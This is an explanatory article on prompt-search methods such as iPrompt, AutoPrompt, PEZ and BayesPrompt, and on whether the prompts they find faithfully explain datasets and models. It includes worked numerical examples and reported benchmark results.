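# Automatically Found Prompts as Explanations of Datasets and Models, and Whether They Are Faithful

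## What does it mean for a prompt to explain a dataset or a model?

An automatically found prompt is text that a search algorithm chooses to add to a language model's inputs so that the model produces the outputs in a dataset. Some of these prompts are readable sentences, and researchers have proposed interpreting them as explanations of the data, and sometimes of the model too. Whether such a sentence does explain the data or the model depends on what we take it to mean.

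*Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026) defines a language model as a machine that predicts the next token, where a token is roughly a word. A token can also be part of a word. For example, "apple" can be one token and "unbelievable" can be three ("un", "believ", "able"). The model takes the text so far and assigns a probability to every token that could follow. To write, it picks one, adds it to the text and repeats the process. A prompt is text that someone supplies with an input, as an instruction or context, to shift these probabilities. An auto-prompt is a prompt that a search algorithm found, whether or not people can read it.

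The model contains a very large collection of numbers, called weights, which training adjusts. Prompting changes what the model computes with its weights but leaves the weights themselves unchanged. In a transformer, the design behind most current language models, each token is first converted into a list of numbers. Each layer reads these lists, computes something from them and adds the result back, so a token's list at any layer is its starting list plus everything the layers so far have added. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on the inner workings of models, describes this running total as a shared channel through which the model's components exchange information. A token's list at a given layer is called an activation. The model computes its probabilities for the next token from the last token's list at the final layer.

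The probability of a text under a model is the product of each token's probability given the tokens before it. This product quickly becomes tiny as the text gets longer, so researchers work with its logarithm, the log-likelihood, which turns the product into a sum. The log-likelihood is never above zero, and values closer to zero mean the text is more probable.

### The inverse problem

Normally, a person writes a prompt to get an answer from a model. For example, if someone puts "Add the inputs" in front of "2 5", the model outputs 7. *iPrompt* (Singh, Morris and colleagues, 2022) does the reverse. It starts with a fixed model and examples such as "2 5 gives 7" and "3 1 gives 4", and searches for a prompt that fits them. The search has a language model propose candidate sentences, then ranks them by how well they work as prompts. In the paper's illustration, it returns "Add the inputs".

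Call the inputs x₁, x₂ and so on, the matching outputs y₁, y₂ and so on, and the candidate prompt s. In simplified notation, the search looks for

$$\hat{s} = \arg\max_{s \in S} \sum_{i} \log p(y_i \mid s, x_i)$$

that is, the prompt under which the model gives the correct outputs the highest total log-likelihood. Some invented numbers show what this does. Suppose that without any prompt the model gives the correct outputs, 7 and 4, a probability of 0.1 each. The two logarithms add up to about −4.6. Suppose that "Add the inputs" raises both probabilities to 0.9. The total climbs to about −0.2, and the sentence beats the blank.

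Singh and colleagues restrict the set S to fluent strings because they want a dataset explanation, meaning a sentence a person can understand that states how the outputs depend on the inputs. Without this restriction, the formula could select a run of incongruous tokens that happens to score well. For an addition dataset, any wording synonymous with "Add the inputs" would do.

### What "Add the inputs" might claim

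A reader who sees this sentence at the end of a search could take away any of the following:

- It is *true of the data*. In every example the output is the sum of the two inputs.
- It *works as a prompt*. A model that receives the sentence along with "2 5" outputs 7, and gets the other pairs right as well.
- It *describes the computation*. A model that outputs 7 does so by adding 2 and 5.

The search measures only whether the sentence works as a prompt. Concluding that the sentence is true of the data requires more. Singh and colleagues state as a core assumption that accurate prompts lead a model to give the correct output a higher probability. This means that accurate prompts score well, but inferring accuracy from a high score also requires that inaccurate prompts score badly.

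"Add the inputs" can be true of the data and still not improve the score, if the model cannot add. A prompt can also work without describing how the data was produced. If the dataset held only the pair "2 2 gives 4", "Multiply the inputs" would work just as well, even if whoever made the dataset was adding. The pair "2 5 gives 7" rules out multiplication, but other rules still fit any finite list of examples. For instance, "add the inputs, and subtract 20 if the result is over 20" agrees with plain addition on all pairs of single digits, whose sums are at most 18. "True of the data" is therefore slightly ambiguous, because a sentence can be true of the listed examples without being true of the process that produced them.

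The distinction that causes the most trouble is between a prompt that works and a prompt that describes the model's computation. Suppose one model has learned a procedure for adding any numbers it is given, while another looks up answers in a memorised table of small sums. Given "Add the inputs" followed by "2 5", both output 7. The prompt is true of the data and works for both models, but it describes only the first model's computation correctly.

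The sentence works on the second model, even though that model does not add, because a prompt can select a behaviour without describing it. The model may hold another table for products, and "Add the inputs" steers it to the table of sums. The prompt then reliably selects the right table, but it carries no information about how the model learned the sums or how it stores them.

This worry is plausible for small arithmetic problems. The addition dataset in *iPrompt* contains 100 examples, such as 9 and 7 giving 16, and a table with 100 entries can cover every ordered pair of single digits. On a dataset that small, a model that adds and a model that has memorised the table could give the same answers. One remedy is a counterfactual test, which changes the input and checks whether the model still behaves as the explanation predicts. For example, a model that relies on a table of single-digit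 sums would have no entry for 46 plus 87.

Getting 46 plus 87 right would still not show that the model adds, because it could be using a third method. Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) argue in *Arithmetic Without Algorithms* that language models do arithmetic with a "bag of heuristics", which is neither memorisation nor a general algorithm. It consists of many simple rules, each responding to something like whether one of the numbers falls within a certain range, which together favour the correct answer. Such a model could get many sums right that it had never encountered, yet "it adds the inputs" would remain a doubtful description of how it does so.

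The doubt is partly a disagreement over the word "adds". Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, draw on the three levels of analysis that David Marr set out in 1982 for any machine that processes information. The computational level covers what the machine computes and why. The algorithmic level covers the procedure it uses and how it represents the inputs internally. The implementation level covers the physical realisation, which for a neural network means multiplying matrices on a chip. Someone who says that a model "adds" may mean only that its outputs are sums. At the computational level, that is a fair description of the adding model, the table and the bag of heuristics, as long as their answers agree. But the claim that a prompt describes the computation is about the algorithmic level, where the three models differ.

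Ayonrinde and Jaburi have two terms for this. An explanation has *behavioural* faithfulness if it yields the same outputs as the model, and *explanatory* faithfulness to the extent that its intermediate steps match the model's intermediate activations, layer by layer. "Add the inputs" has no intermediate steps to compare with the activations, so one would first have to spell it out, for example as "add the last digits, carry if needed, add the first digits". According to *From Mechanistic to Compositional Interpretability* (2026), which uses the same two terms, methods that explain a model after training typically aim for behavioural faithfulness. A search that scores prompts by the outputs they produce is one such method.

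There may also be computations that no sentence can explain. Ayonrinde and Jaburi's Principle of Explanatory Optimism is a conjecture that people can understand the algorithms networks learn when they generalise beyond their training data. Barez and colleagues note recent doubts about whether everything meaningful inside a model has a faithful description in human language. Even if no sentence faithfully describes the computation behind some task, a search over English sentences will still return the best-scoring one it found.

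### Where the labels come from

So far "the model" has meant the model that reads the prompt. The outputs in the dataset also have a source, which determines what the explanation is about.

The pair "2 5 gives 7" could come from the world or from a model. If someone looked it up, measured it or worked it out, the language model used in the search is only an instrument for finding the pattern. The resulting sentence explains a model only if the pair came from that model, meaning someone entered "2 5" and wrote down the output. *Rethinking Interpretability in the Era of Large Language Models* (Singh, Inala and colleagues, 2024) makes a similar distinction. Explaining an existing language model is useful for auditing it, for instance for fairness or alignment, while explaining a dataset means using a language model to help analyse data about something else.

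The difference matters when the dataset contains a mistake, such as the line "9 7 gives 15". A good explanation of the arithmetic ignores this line as noise. But if we want to explain the model that produced it, the line may well be the most informative one in the dataset, and "Add the inputs" fails to account for it.

Older explanation methods faced the same choice. In *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020) discuss methods that give each input feature of a model a numerical share of the credit for an output. In one of their examples, a bank uses an algorithm to decide on loans, and a rejected applicant wants to know what to change to get one. The explanation has to concern the bank's particular model, so a feature that the model ignores should receive no credit, however closely it tracks the features the model does use. In the other example, a biologist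 trains a model on gene activity in leukaemia patients to learn which genes affect the response to a drug. The biologist is not interested in that particular model, and many others would fit the data equally well, so it makes sense to spread the credit over all the genes that carry information about the response, including ones the trained model leaves out. Chen and colleagues conclude that neither kind of explanation is right in every case.

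A biologist needs only a sentence that is true of the data. It does not matter whether the language model that helped find the sentence adds, looks things up or does something stranger. An auditor, however, needs to know how the audited model works. Even when that model produced every label, the labels record what it output and not how it got there, so a sentence that fits all of them is at best a correct summary of its behaviour. The model that scores the candidate sentences also need not be the one that supplied the labels. If the scorer does well with "Add the inputs", that shows only how the scorer responds to the phrase, and the audited model could work quite differently.

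### Faithfulness and plausibility

Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, define two terms that help describe what the auditor is missing. *Plausibility* is how convincing an explanation is to people, and *faithfulness* is how accurately it reflects the process by which the model reached its output. They credit earlier authors with both criteria and trace the phrase "faithful interpretability" to 1985. They complained that researchers kept confusing the two criteria or did not say which one they were evaluating.

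Their example of the harm is a judge who sees a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with an explanation, and believes the explanation reflects the model's reasoning. An obviously bad explanation would at least put the judge on guard. They write that a plausible but unfaithful one may be the worst case.

Several of Jacovi and Goldberg's recommendations apply directly to prompts. People should not judge faithfulness by looking at an explanation, because anyone who could tell whether it matched the model would already understand the model and would not need the explanation. Human ratings therefore measure plausibility. Comparing explanations with correct answers supplied by people does not measure faithfulness either, since a faithful explanation has to cover the model's mistakes as well as its successes. An explanation can also be useful without being faithful. Jacovi and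 Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users would learn to trust the nicer-looking explanations and make better decisions, although the highlighting has nothing to do with how the model works.

Jacovi and Goldberg find that existing tests of faithfulness rest on a few unstated assumptions, one of which is that two models make the same predictions if and only if they use the same reasoning process. The adding model and the table are a counterexample, because they give the same answers on single digits by different processes. Barez and colleagues make the general point that models with identical input–output behaviour may implement radically different computations, one relying on something robust and the other on a brittle shortcut. Matching outputs therefore don't establish that an explanation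 is faithful. But models with the same reasoning process do make the same predictions, so an explanation that implies an output the model does not give is unfaithful at least for that input.

Jacovi and Goldberg also warn against treating faithfulness as all or nothing. An explanation is an approximation that loses information, so with enough effort someone will find an input on which it fails. They prefer to ask how faithful an explanation is for a given model and task, or for a given region of inputs. For example, "Add the inputs" might explain a model well on four-digit sums, which are too numerous for a small table, but poorly on single-digit sums, whose answers the model might have memorized.

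The sentence does very well on the other criterion. It is short and grammatical, and anyone can check it against the examples in a few seconds. This makes it easy to believe more about the model than the sentence justifies. Barez and colleagues see a similar bias in research on model internals, where researchers often show that their explanations are understandable and pay less attention to whether they match the mechanism. Prompt search has this bias built in, because the fluency requirement selects sentences that people can read and the log-likelihood selects sentences that produce the right outputs. Neither measure would change if the adding model were replaced with a table that gave every answer the same probability as the model does.

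## How does a computer search for a prompt, and why do the best-scoring strings come out unreadable?

A prompt search looks for the string of tokens that gives the highest log-likelihood, but there are far too many strings to try them all. A vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows 2.5 billion two-token prompts and about 3 × 10²³ five-token prompts. Even at a billion prompts a second, scoring all the five-token prompts would take around ten million years. The number of prompts grows exponentially with length, and scoring a single prompt usually takes at least one run of the model (Zhou and Ou, 2026, *BayesPO*).

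A model's weights are also far too numerous for trial and error, but training can adjust them in tiny steps. It uses a gradient, which gives, for each weight, how fast the score would rise if that weight increased slightly. Tokens can't be adjusted in tiny steps, because there are no words partway between "see" and "add". But the model first converts each token into a list of numbers, called its embedding, and a gradient can be computed for those numbers.

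### AutoPrompt

Shin, Razeghi and colleagues (2020), in *AutoPrompt*, use that gradient to decide which tokens are worth trying. They worked with BERT and RoBERTa, two models that fill in a blank in a text instead of continuing it. To classify a film review, they put a few extra tokens and a blank after the review and looked at which words the model considered likely for the blank. Some words count towards "positive" (such as "marvelous") and others towards "negative" (such as "worse"). The extra tokens are the prompt, and they are the same for every review. The search for them goes like this:

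1. Fill every slot in the prompt with a placeholder.
2. Run the model on a batch of examples. For one slot, compute the gradient of the correct labels' log-likelihood with respect to the embedding in that slot.
3. Take the dot product of this gradient with the embedding of every token in the vocabulary (multiply the matching numbers and add up the results). Shortlist the k tokens with the highest dot products.
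4. Put each shortlisted token into the slot and run the model to measure the actual likelihood, using a separate batch of examples.
5. Keep the best token and repeat from step 2.

The program also checks the current prompt on held-out data after every round, and at the end it returns the best one it found. In symbols, the shortlist is

$$V_{\text{cand}} = \underset{w \in V}{\text{top-}k} \left[ e_w^{\top} \, \nabla \log p(y \mid x_{\text{prompt}}) \right]$$

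where V is the vocabulary, e_w is the embedding of token w, y is the correct label and x_prompt is the review together with the prompt. The dot product works as a ranking because of a standard approximation: if the embedding in a slot changes from e to e_w, the log-likelihood changes by roughly the dot product of (e_w − e) with the gradient. The part that involves e is the same for every candidate, so it doesn't affect the order.

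Making the shortlist takes about as much compute as running the model once forwards and once backwards. Testing it takes another k runs. Shin and colleagues set k between 10 and 100, so this takes much less compute than testing the whole vocabulary.

### One replacement by hand

In a made-up example, the prompt "___ the inputs" has one slot, the vocabulary has three words, and each word's embedding has two numbers. The slot currently holds "see". With that prompt, the total log-likelihood for "2 5" and "3 1" is −4.6, the same as without any prompt in the earlier example. Suppose the gradient is (2, −1).

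| Word | Embedding | Dot product with gradient | Estimated log-likelihood | Measured log-likelihood |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| see (current) | (0, 1) | −1 | | −4.6 |
| add | (1, 0) | 2 | −1.6 | −0.2 |
| count | (2, 1) | 3 | −0.6 | −6.0 |

Replacing "see" with "count" raises the dot product from −1 to 3, so the estimate also rises by 4, from −4.6 to −0.6, which puts "count" at the top of the shortlist. If k is 2, the program tests both "count" and "add". "Count the inputs" does worse than the prompt it would replace, perhaps because the model answers "2", the number of inputs. "Add the inputs" does much better than its estimate, so the program keeps it. If k were 1, the program would not have tested "add".

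The estimate for "count" is so far off because the gradient describes the slope at the embedding of "see", and "count" is some distance away, where the slope may be quite different. Cardoso, Oliveira and Martins (2026) checked how much this matters in *ADAPT*, on the related task of searching for text that strongly activates a chosen feature inside Gemma 2 2B. The tokens that turned out to be improvements were spread almost evenly over the shortlist, although the largest improvements were concentrated near the top. The ranking is therefore informative but very noisy, at least for that model and task, so testing the candidates is essential.

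Greedy coordinate gradient (GCG), an optimiser from 2023, relies on the same estimate. It makes a shortlist of tokens for each slot and builds a batch of new prompts, each of which changes one random slot to a random token from that slot's shortlist. It runs the model on all of them and keeps the best. Like AutoPrompt, it only moves to nearby strings, so it can get stuck. Cardoso and colleagues found that GCG runs from the same starting prompt often ended with quite different scores.

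### Rounding a soft prompt

Another option is to let the embeddings take any values and tune them with ordinary gradient descent. The result is called a soft prompt. Its embeddings generally don't belong to any token, so it can't be read as text. Replacing each embedding with the nearest token gives readable tokens, but the new prompt can perform badly. In the toy vocabulary, suppose the best soft embedding is (1.6, 0.5). The nearest word is "count", the worst of the three words, at a distance of 0.64, while "add" is 0.78 away.

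*Hard Prompts Made Easy* (Wen, Jain and colleagues, 2023) cites earlier evidence that such rounding strongly degrades performance. Its algorithm, PEZ, rounds at every step instead of only at the end. PEZ stores a soft prompt, rounds a copy of it to real tokens, computes the gradient for the rounded copy and uses that gradient to update the soft prompt. Small updates can then add up until a different token becomes the nearest. On film reviews with GPT-2 Large, PEZ prompts reached about 88% accuracy, compared with 93% for soft prompts. Many of the prompts PEZ found for classifying news articles were uninterpretable, though others included sensible words such as "BBC".

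### Why the winners are unreadable

AutoPrompt's best prompt for RoBERTa on film reviews was "atmosphere alot dialogue Clone totally", which scored 91.4% on the test set. A prompt that Shin and colleagues wrote by hand, "this movie was", scored 85.2%.

Nando Tezoh, Umar and colleagues (2026), in *BayesPrompt*, argue that strings like this are what we should expect from the way researchers set up the problem. They study a simple version of it, in which there is a single answer a and the search looks for a question q that leads to it. The usual objective is

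$$\min_{q} \; \left[ -\log P(a \mid q) \right]$$

They call this problem ill-posed. Very many strings make a given answer probable, and nothing in the objective favours the ones a person might write. Readable strings are a tiny fraction of all strings, so it would be a coincidence if the very best one were readable. Their alternative is

$$\min_{q} \; \left[ -\log P(a \mid q) - \log P(q) \right]$$

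The new term contains the prior P(q), the probability a language model gives to the question as a piece of text. By Bayes' rule, P(q | a) is proportional to P(a | q) times P(q). Minimising the second objective therefore finds the most probable question given the answer, while minimising the first finds the question that makes the answer most probable.

These can be very different questions. Suppose a readable question gives the answer a probability of 0.5, and a string of gibberish gives it 0.99. As pieces of text, the readable question has a probability of 10⁻¹² and the gibberish 10⁻⁴⁰. (These numbers are invented.) Lower is better in both objectives:

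| | −log P(a given q) | −log P(q) | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Readable question | 0.69 | 27.6 | 28.3 |
| Gibberish | 0.01 | 92.1 | 92.1 |

The gibberish wins narrowly on the first objective and loses by a wide margin on the second.

*Toward Human Readable Prompt Tuning* (Shi, Han and colleagues, 2022) had already combined a fluency term with random sampling. Nando Tezoh and colleagues mainly add the diagnosis, a different sampler and a better starting point.

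### Sampling questions

The method draws questions at random in proportion to P(q | a) instead of looking for the single best one. It uses the Metropolis–Hastings algorithm, which starts from some question and proposes a long series of small random edits, accepting some and rejecting the rest. It proposes replacing one or two tokens in 60% of steps, inserting a token in 20% and deleting one in 20%. For replacements and insertions, a language model supplies the new token by predicting what could follow the text to its left, so most proposals are at least locally fluent.

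If the current question is q and the edited one is q′, the algorithm accepts the edit with probability

$$\alpha = \min\left(1, \; \frac{P(a, q')\, Q(q \mid q')}{P(a, q)\, Q(q' \mid q)}\right)$$

Here P(a, q) is P(a | q) times P(q), and Q(q′ | q) is the chance of proposing q′ when the current question is q. The Q terms correct for edits that are easier to propose than to undo. If an edit and its reversal are equally likely to be proposed, these terms cancel, and the algorithm always accepts an edit that doubles P(a, q) and accepts one that halves it half of the time. It can therefore pass through a worse question on the way to a better one, which is difficult for AutoPrompt because it chooses edits greedily.

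A series that starts from a string of random tokens could take extremely long to reach anything sensible, although in theory the starting point doesn't matter. Nando Tezoh and colleagues start from a question written by a reverse language model, which predicts text from right to left. They made this model by fine-tuning Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, which has about a billion weights, on question–answer pairs with all tokens in reverse order. Given a reversed answer, it writes a question from the last token to the first. The question is usually fluent, even if it doesn't make the answer very likely.

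### The test on 371 questions

They tested the sampler on 371 question–answer pairs from NQ-Open, a dataset of short factual questions, using a version of the same Llama model fine-tuned on that dataset. For each answer, the sampler and three optimisers (GCG, GCG with the prior added to its objective, and PEZ) each generated a question.

The sampler's questions were the most fluent and came closest to the original questions in fluency. A language model acting as judge picked the sampler's question as the most plausible in 329 of the 371 cases. However, the sampler's questions gave the target answer a somewhat lower probability than the original questions did. Many of plain GCG's strings were gibberish that made the answer much more probable than the original question did.

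That margin overstates the sampler's advantage, because the sampler started from the reverse model's questions while the optimisers started from random tokens. GCG with the prior still produced gibberish when it started from random tokens, even though its objective penalised gibberish. When it started from the reverse model's questions, its prompts were much more fluent and it came close to the sampler on both measures, though the model's confidence in the answer fell somewhat. So the missing prior explains why the best-scoring string is unreadable, but adding it does not guarantee that a search will find a readable one. A greedy search that starts from gibberish can stay there, because changing one token rarely makes a nonsensical string sensible.

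The examples are also worse than the small loss of confidence suggests. For the answer "Roger Federer", the sampler produced "who won the world's best men's player award in 2018 tennis wikipedia page", and the model did give that answer. But in the thirteen examples printed in the paper, the model gave the target answer to the sampler's question only twice. In place of a question about when Texas joined the United States, the sampler produced "when did the t book first be around", and the model replied "around 1960". GCG's strings also mostly missed the target in these examples. A model this small may well get many of the original questions wrong, and if so, coming close to their level of confidence is an easy standard to meet.

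### From one answer to a dataset

A dataset explanation has to work for many inputs at once, but this experiment had no inputs, only a single answer each time. Many questions have the answer "Roger Federer", and none of them describes a pattern across examples. The experiment therefore does not show whether the method would find "Add the inputs" from a list of sums.

The balance between the two terms also depends on the size of the dataset, because the total counts the prior once but adds a likelihood for every example. In the invented numbers above, the gibberish scores 0.68 higher than the readable prompt on the answer and 64.5 lower on the prior. If it had the same advantage on every example, it would overtake the readable prompt at about 95 examples, and the addition dataset in *iPrompt* has 100. A researcher can prevent this by giving the prior more weight, but then has to decide how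 much readability should count.

Zhou and Ou do apply the idea to datasets, though very small ones. They use the unweighted sum with six examples per task, on 24 tasks such as making words plural or finding a word's second letter. Their sampler started from prompts written by another language model and raised average accuracy from 60.04% to 63.23%. The objective improved in every case they highlight, but accuracy did not always improve. On a task called Membership, the objective fell from 324 to 147 (lower is better) while test accuracy dropped from 81% to 49%. They suspect that the new prompt contained a length requirement that happened to suit the six examples.

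More data should reduce this kind of overfitting, but likelihood may also be a poor guide for other reasons. *GFlowPO* (Cho, Kim and colleagues, 2026), which also combines a prior with a score on the training examples, found that likelihood on those examples was only weakly correlated with test accuracy for most of its tasks. It replaced likelihood with the number of examples the model got right.

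A readable prompt can work well on new data without stating the pattern. Shi and colleagues found that GPT-2 Large classified film reviews with 87.5% accuracy when given the prompt *Kubrick, "The Shining*, compared with 87.6% for a string of gibberish and 66.5% for no prompt. The prompt does not mention judging whether a review is positive, and none of the other prompts they found described the task either. They thought this might be because GPT-2 Large had not been trained to follow instructions. Their analysis suggests that the prompts worked by bringing up the right topic and correcting the model's bias towards one of the labels.

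The models Zhou and Ou used did have that training, and their prompts all began with "The instruction was to", so the prompts at least look like task descriptions. In one task, the input is a pair of animals and the correct output is the larger one. Accuracy rose from 51% to 66% with the sampler's prompt, which included the words "take two numbers and find the one that is more significant".

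## How does iPrompt find a readable explanation, and how often is it right?

AutoPrompt and similar methods assemble a prompt from tokens, and a researcher who wants English has to push the search towards it. iPrompt gets English more easily because a language model writes every candidate. Singh and colleagues posted the method in October 2022, and the published version, *Explaining Data Patterns in Natural Language with Language Models* (Singh, Morris and colleagues, 2023), appeared at the BlackboxNLP workshop in December 2023. It presented prompt search as a way to explain data as well as to get better answers. Its results are dated, though, because the main experiments use GPT-J, a 2021 model with 6 billion weights and no special training in following instructions.

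### The loop

Nobody can score every fluent string, so iPrompt works on a small pool of candidates:

1. Give GPT-J a few examples from the dataset, followed by the word "prompt" and a colon, and let it continue the text. Each continuation is a candidate.
2. Use each candidate as a prompt on single examples and measure the log-likelihood of the correct output. Keep the candidates with the best scores.
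3. Cut each of these off at a random point and have GPT-J write several new endings, again with examples in view. Go back to step 2.

In the experiments, the pool holds eight candidates and each gets four new endings, so each round has 32 to score. The program also adds some entirely new candidates each round to keep the search from getting stuck on mediocre ones, and it requires every candidate in the pool to start with a different token. On most tasks, a penalty on repeated tokens discourages GPT-J from copying the examples.

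iPrompt's score has no term for fluency. Its prompts are fluent because a language model proposes them, whereas *BayesPrompt* puts a preference for ordinary text into its objective. iPrompt needs no gradients, so it needs much less memory than AutoPrompt. One drawback is that step 3 replaces only the end of a prompt, so a good ending that follows a poor opening is lost.

### A run on sums

Singh and colleagues illustrate the loop with the addition dataset. Suppose GPT-J first generates "Combine the numbers", "Return the output", "Sum in order" and "Compute the output". The second and fourth would fit any task and do little to make 7 likely after "2 5", so the ranking keeps "Combine the numbers" and "Sum in order". The program shortens these to "Combine the" and "Sum", and GPT-J completes them as "Combine the numbers", "Combine both arguments", "Sum the numbers" and "Sum all inputs". After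 another round of scoring, "Sum the numbers" might rank first.

The best prompt from the real run was less tidy. It was "Create a function named 'sum", with an unclosed quotation mark because prompts were limited to six tokens. Many of the other results also read like programming exercises, presumably because GPT-J's training text included a lot of code. iPrompt found "Write a function called double_" for doubling a number and "Implement a function to find Fib" for the Fibonacci numbers. These are odd descriptions of a dataset, but a reader can guess the pattern from them. AutoPrompt's best string for addition included "Returns Adding togetherFont accomplish".

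### Does the right sentence get the best score?

Singh and colleagues tested their core assumption, that prompts that accurately describe a dataset score well, on four arithmetic datasets. They filled the blank in the template "Return the ___ of the inputs" with different keywords and measured how accurately several models answered. No keyword worked with the small models. GPT-J and the much larger GPT-3 were accurate only when the keyword matched the dataset. For models of that size, searching for the prompt that works best therefore seemed a reasonable way to find the one that correctly describes the data.

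It is a narrow check. Every sentence in it comes from one template and names a definite operation, so the true sentence competes only against clearly false ones. A real search compares thousands of strings, and most of them, like "Return the output", are neither true nor false of the data. The check gives no information about whether one of those could score as well as the truth. (Models can also do well with instructions that are plainly misleading, which is a separate problem.)

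### How often it found the pattern

The main test covers 40 datasets whose true descriptions are known. Ten are mathematical, such as squaring a number. Ten are language tasks from the Allen NLI collection, such as naming a country's capital or telling whether a dish is vegetarian. The other twenty come from an earlier benchmark, instruction induction. Singh and colleagues compared iPrompt with AutoPrompt and with a single-shot method, in which the model sees some examples and writes a description without ranking or revision.

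They used three measures. *Percent correct* is how often the top prompt contains one of a few keywords chosen for the task. *Mean reciprocal rank* also gives partial credit when a keyword first appears lower on the ranked list. It is 1 divided by the position of the first prompt that contains a keyword, averaged over datasets. If a keyword first appears in first place on one dataset and fourth on another, the score is (1 + 0.25) / 2 = 0.625. For the *human score*, four machine learning doctoral students who were not involved in the study saw the true and generated descriptions side by side and rated how interpretable and accurate the generated one was, from 1 to 5.

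| Collection | Measure | iPrompt | AutoPrompt | Single-shot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maths | Human score (%) | 60 | 25 | 20 |
| | Mean reciprocal rank | 0.69 | 0.14 | 0.08 |
| | Correct (%) | 60 | 13 | 3 |
| Allen NLI | Human score (%) | 56 | 21 | 25 |
| | Mean reciprocal rank | 0.41 | 0.07 | 0.06 |
| | Correct (%) | 37 | 7 | 1 |
| Instruction induction | Human score (%) | 42 | 21 | 23 |
| | Mean reciprocal rank | 0.35 | 0.09 | 0.04 |
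| | Correct (%) | 28 | 8 | 1 |

iPrompt wins everywhere by a wide margin, but on both language collections its top prompt is wrong more often than right. The human scores may also look better than they are. The lowest is 20%, which is what a rating of 1 out of 5 becomes if one divides by five. If that is how the researchers converted the ratings, iPrompt's 60% on maths is a 3 out of 5.

Many of the failures come from GPT-J, not the search. Even with the correct prompt, GPT-J answered only 54.0% of the maths questions and 9.0% of the Allen NLI questions correctly. If a model can't do the task, a true description of the task can't raise its score, so the search won't rank that description higher. Singh and colleagues compared the model's accuracy with iPrompt's success at recovering the description on each dataset, and found that iPrompt did well where the model could do the task.

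iPrompt found a keyword for 37% of the Allen NLI tasks even though GPT-J got only 9% of the answers right. This is probably because accuracy requires an exact match, while log-likelihood also reflects smaller improvements. A good description might raise the probability of the right synonym from one in ten thousand to one in a hundred. The model would still output some other word, but the description would score much better than other descriptions.

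### What counts as correct

For the addition dataset, a prompt counts as correct if it contains "add", "sum" or "+". "Create a function named 'sum" passes. The check would also accept "Do not add the inputs" and reject "Work out the total". If it ignores capital letters and accepts parts of words, it also passes AutoPrompt's "Returns Adding togetherFont accomplish", which is not a readable explanation.

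Other prompts in the paper's full list show that a prompt can contain the right keyword without correctly describing the task. For a task that asks for the first of two numbers, iPrompt found "Find first digit of given number", which has the right word but describes a different operation. For judging whether a dish is vegetarian, it found "Are you a vegetarian?", and for labelling sentences by sentiment, it found "I'm voting 'negative'". These prompts reveal the task's topic or one of its labels, but not how the output depends on the input. Some prompts have no apparent connection to the task, such as "You are a lawyer practicing in" for English-to-German translation.

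The human ratings partly solve this problem, because the raters saw the true description and could judge whether a prompt agreed with it, not just whether it sounded plausible. But they gave a single score for "interpretable and accurate" together, so a 3 could mean a clear sentence that is half right or a garbled one that is entirely right. The percentages in the table are best read as how often iPrompt mentioned the right concept. The share of prompts that would let someone apply the rule to a new input must be lower.

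### What each step contributes

Singh and colleagues also removed parts of the method one at a time. In these runs, the full method scores 0.557 on maths, compared with 0.69 in the main results. The set-ups evidently differ, so only comparisons within the table are very informative.

| Version | Mean reciprocal rank, maths | Mean reciprocal rank, Allen NLI |
|---|---|---|
| Full method | 0.557 | 0.278 |
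| No inputs or outputs in view when proposing | 0.400 | 0.015 |
| No inputs in view when proposing | 0.463 | 0.244 |
| No outputs in view when proposing | 0.539 | 0.255 |
| Worked examples in view when scoring | 0.071 | 0.152 |
| No iteration | 0.075 | 0.050 |

iPrompt rarely finds the right explanation without iteration, because GPT-J's first attempts are nearly always bad. The method succeeds by improving the least bad of them over many rounds.

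Adding worked examples during scoring hurts results on maths about as much. The model can infer the task from a few lines like "3 1 gives 4", so the wording of the prompt hardly affects the answer. All prompts then get similar scores, which makes them hard to rank.

When GPT-J proposes prompts without seeing any data, it still scores 0.400 on the maths tasks but almost zero on the language tasks. People commonly do only a few things with one or two numbers, so GPT-J will eventually write "sum" or "square" by chance, and the ranking will pick it out. A good part of the success on maths therefore comes from choosing among a few familiar operations, which is easier than finding a pattern nobody would have guessed.

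The size of the scorer also matters more than the size of the proposer. When a model with 1.3 billion weights proposes the candidates, the average over both collections falls from 0.418 to 0.399. When a model of that size scores them instead, the average falls to 0.211. A weak proposer can still produce the right prompt by chance, but a scorer that can't follow the prompt won't rank it highly.

### Instruction induction and APE

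Two other groups worked on the same problem in 2022. *Instruction Induction* (Honovich, Shaham and colleagues, 2022) introduced a benchmark of 24 tasks. Singh and colleagues took twenty of their datasets from it, and Zhou and Ou later tested their sampler on the 24 tasks. The paper uses the single-shot approach, with no search. The model receives a text that begins "I gave a friend an instruction and five inputs", lists five inputs with their outputs, and ends with "The instruction was". The model then completes the sentence.

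They also proposed grading an instruction by its *execution accuracy*, measured by giving the instruction to a model with new inputs and counting the correct outputs. Instructions written by InstructGPT, a version of GPT-3 trained to follow instructions, scored 43.6 on average, while those written by people scored 66.4. Instructions from the original GPT-3, which was about the same size as InstructGPT, scored 6.5.

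Execution accuracy depends only on a model's outputs, so an instruction can score well even if it describes the task wrongly. For plurals, InstructGPT's most common instruction was to add "s" to the end of each word, which is wrong for many nouns. The model given this instruction often ignored that detail, and in one case turned "life" into "lives". For passive sentences, nearly all of InstructGPT's instructions said to reverse the subject and object, which would turn "The authors supported the scientist" into "The scientist supported the authors". GPT-3's instructions scored higher, although they had nothing to do with the task. A frequent one was "The friend wrote the following output:", which for some reason led the model to rephrase sentences in the passive.

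*Large Language Models Are Human-Level Prompt Engineers* (Zhou, Muresanu and colleagues, 2022) added a selection step. Its method, Automatic Prompt Engineer (APE), has a model write about 50 instructions from a handful of examples and keeps the one with the best execution accuracy. With InstructGPT, APE matched or beat human-written instructions on all 24 tasks. APE can also run more rounds, in which the model writes variations on the best instructions so far, but Zhou and colleagues found that this helped only marginally and left it out by default.

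That seems to contradict the finding that iPrompt performs far worse without iteration, but the two methods start from very different proposals. On the plurals task, all of InstructGPT's instructions had reasonable accuracy before any selection, so little remained to improve. GPT-J had far fewer weights, no instruction training and a six-token limit, and iteration probably makes up for the weaker proposals that result.

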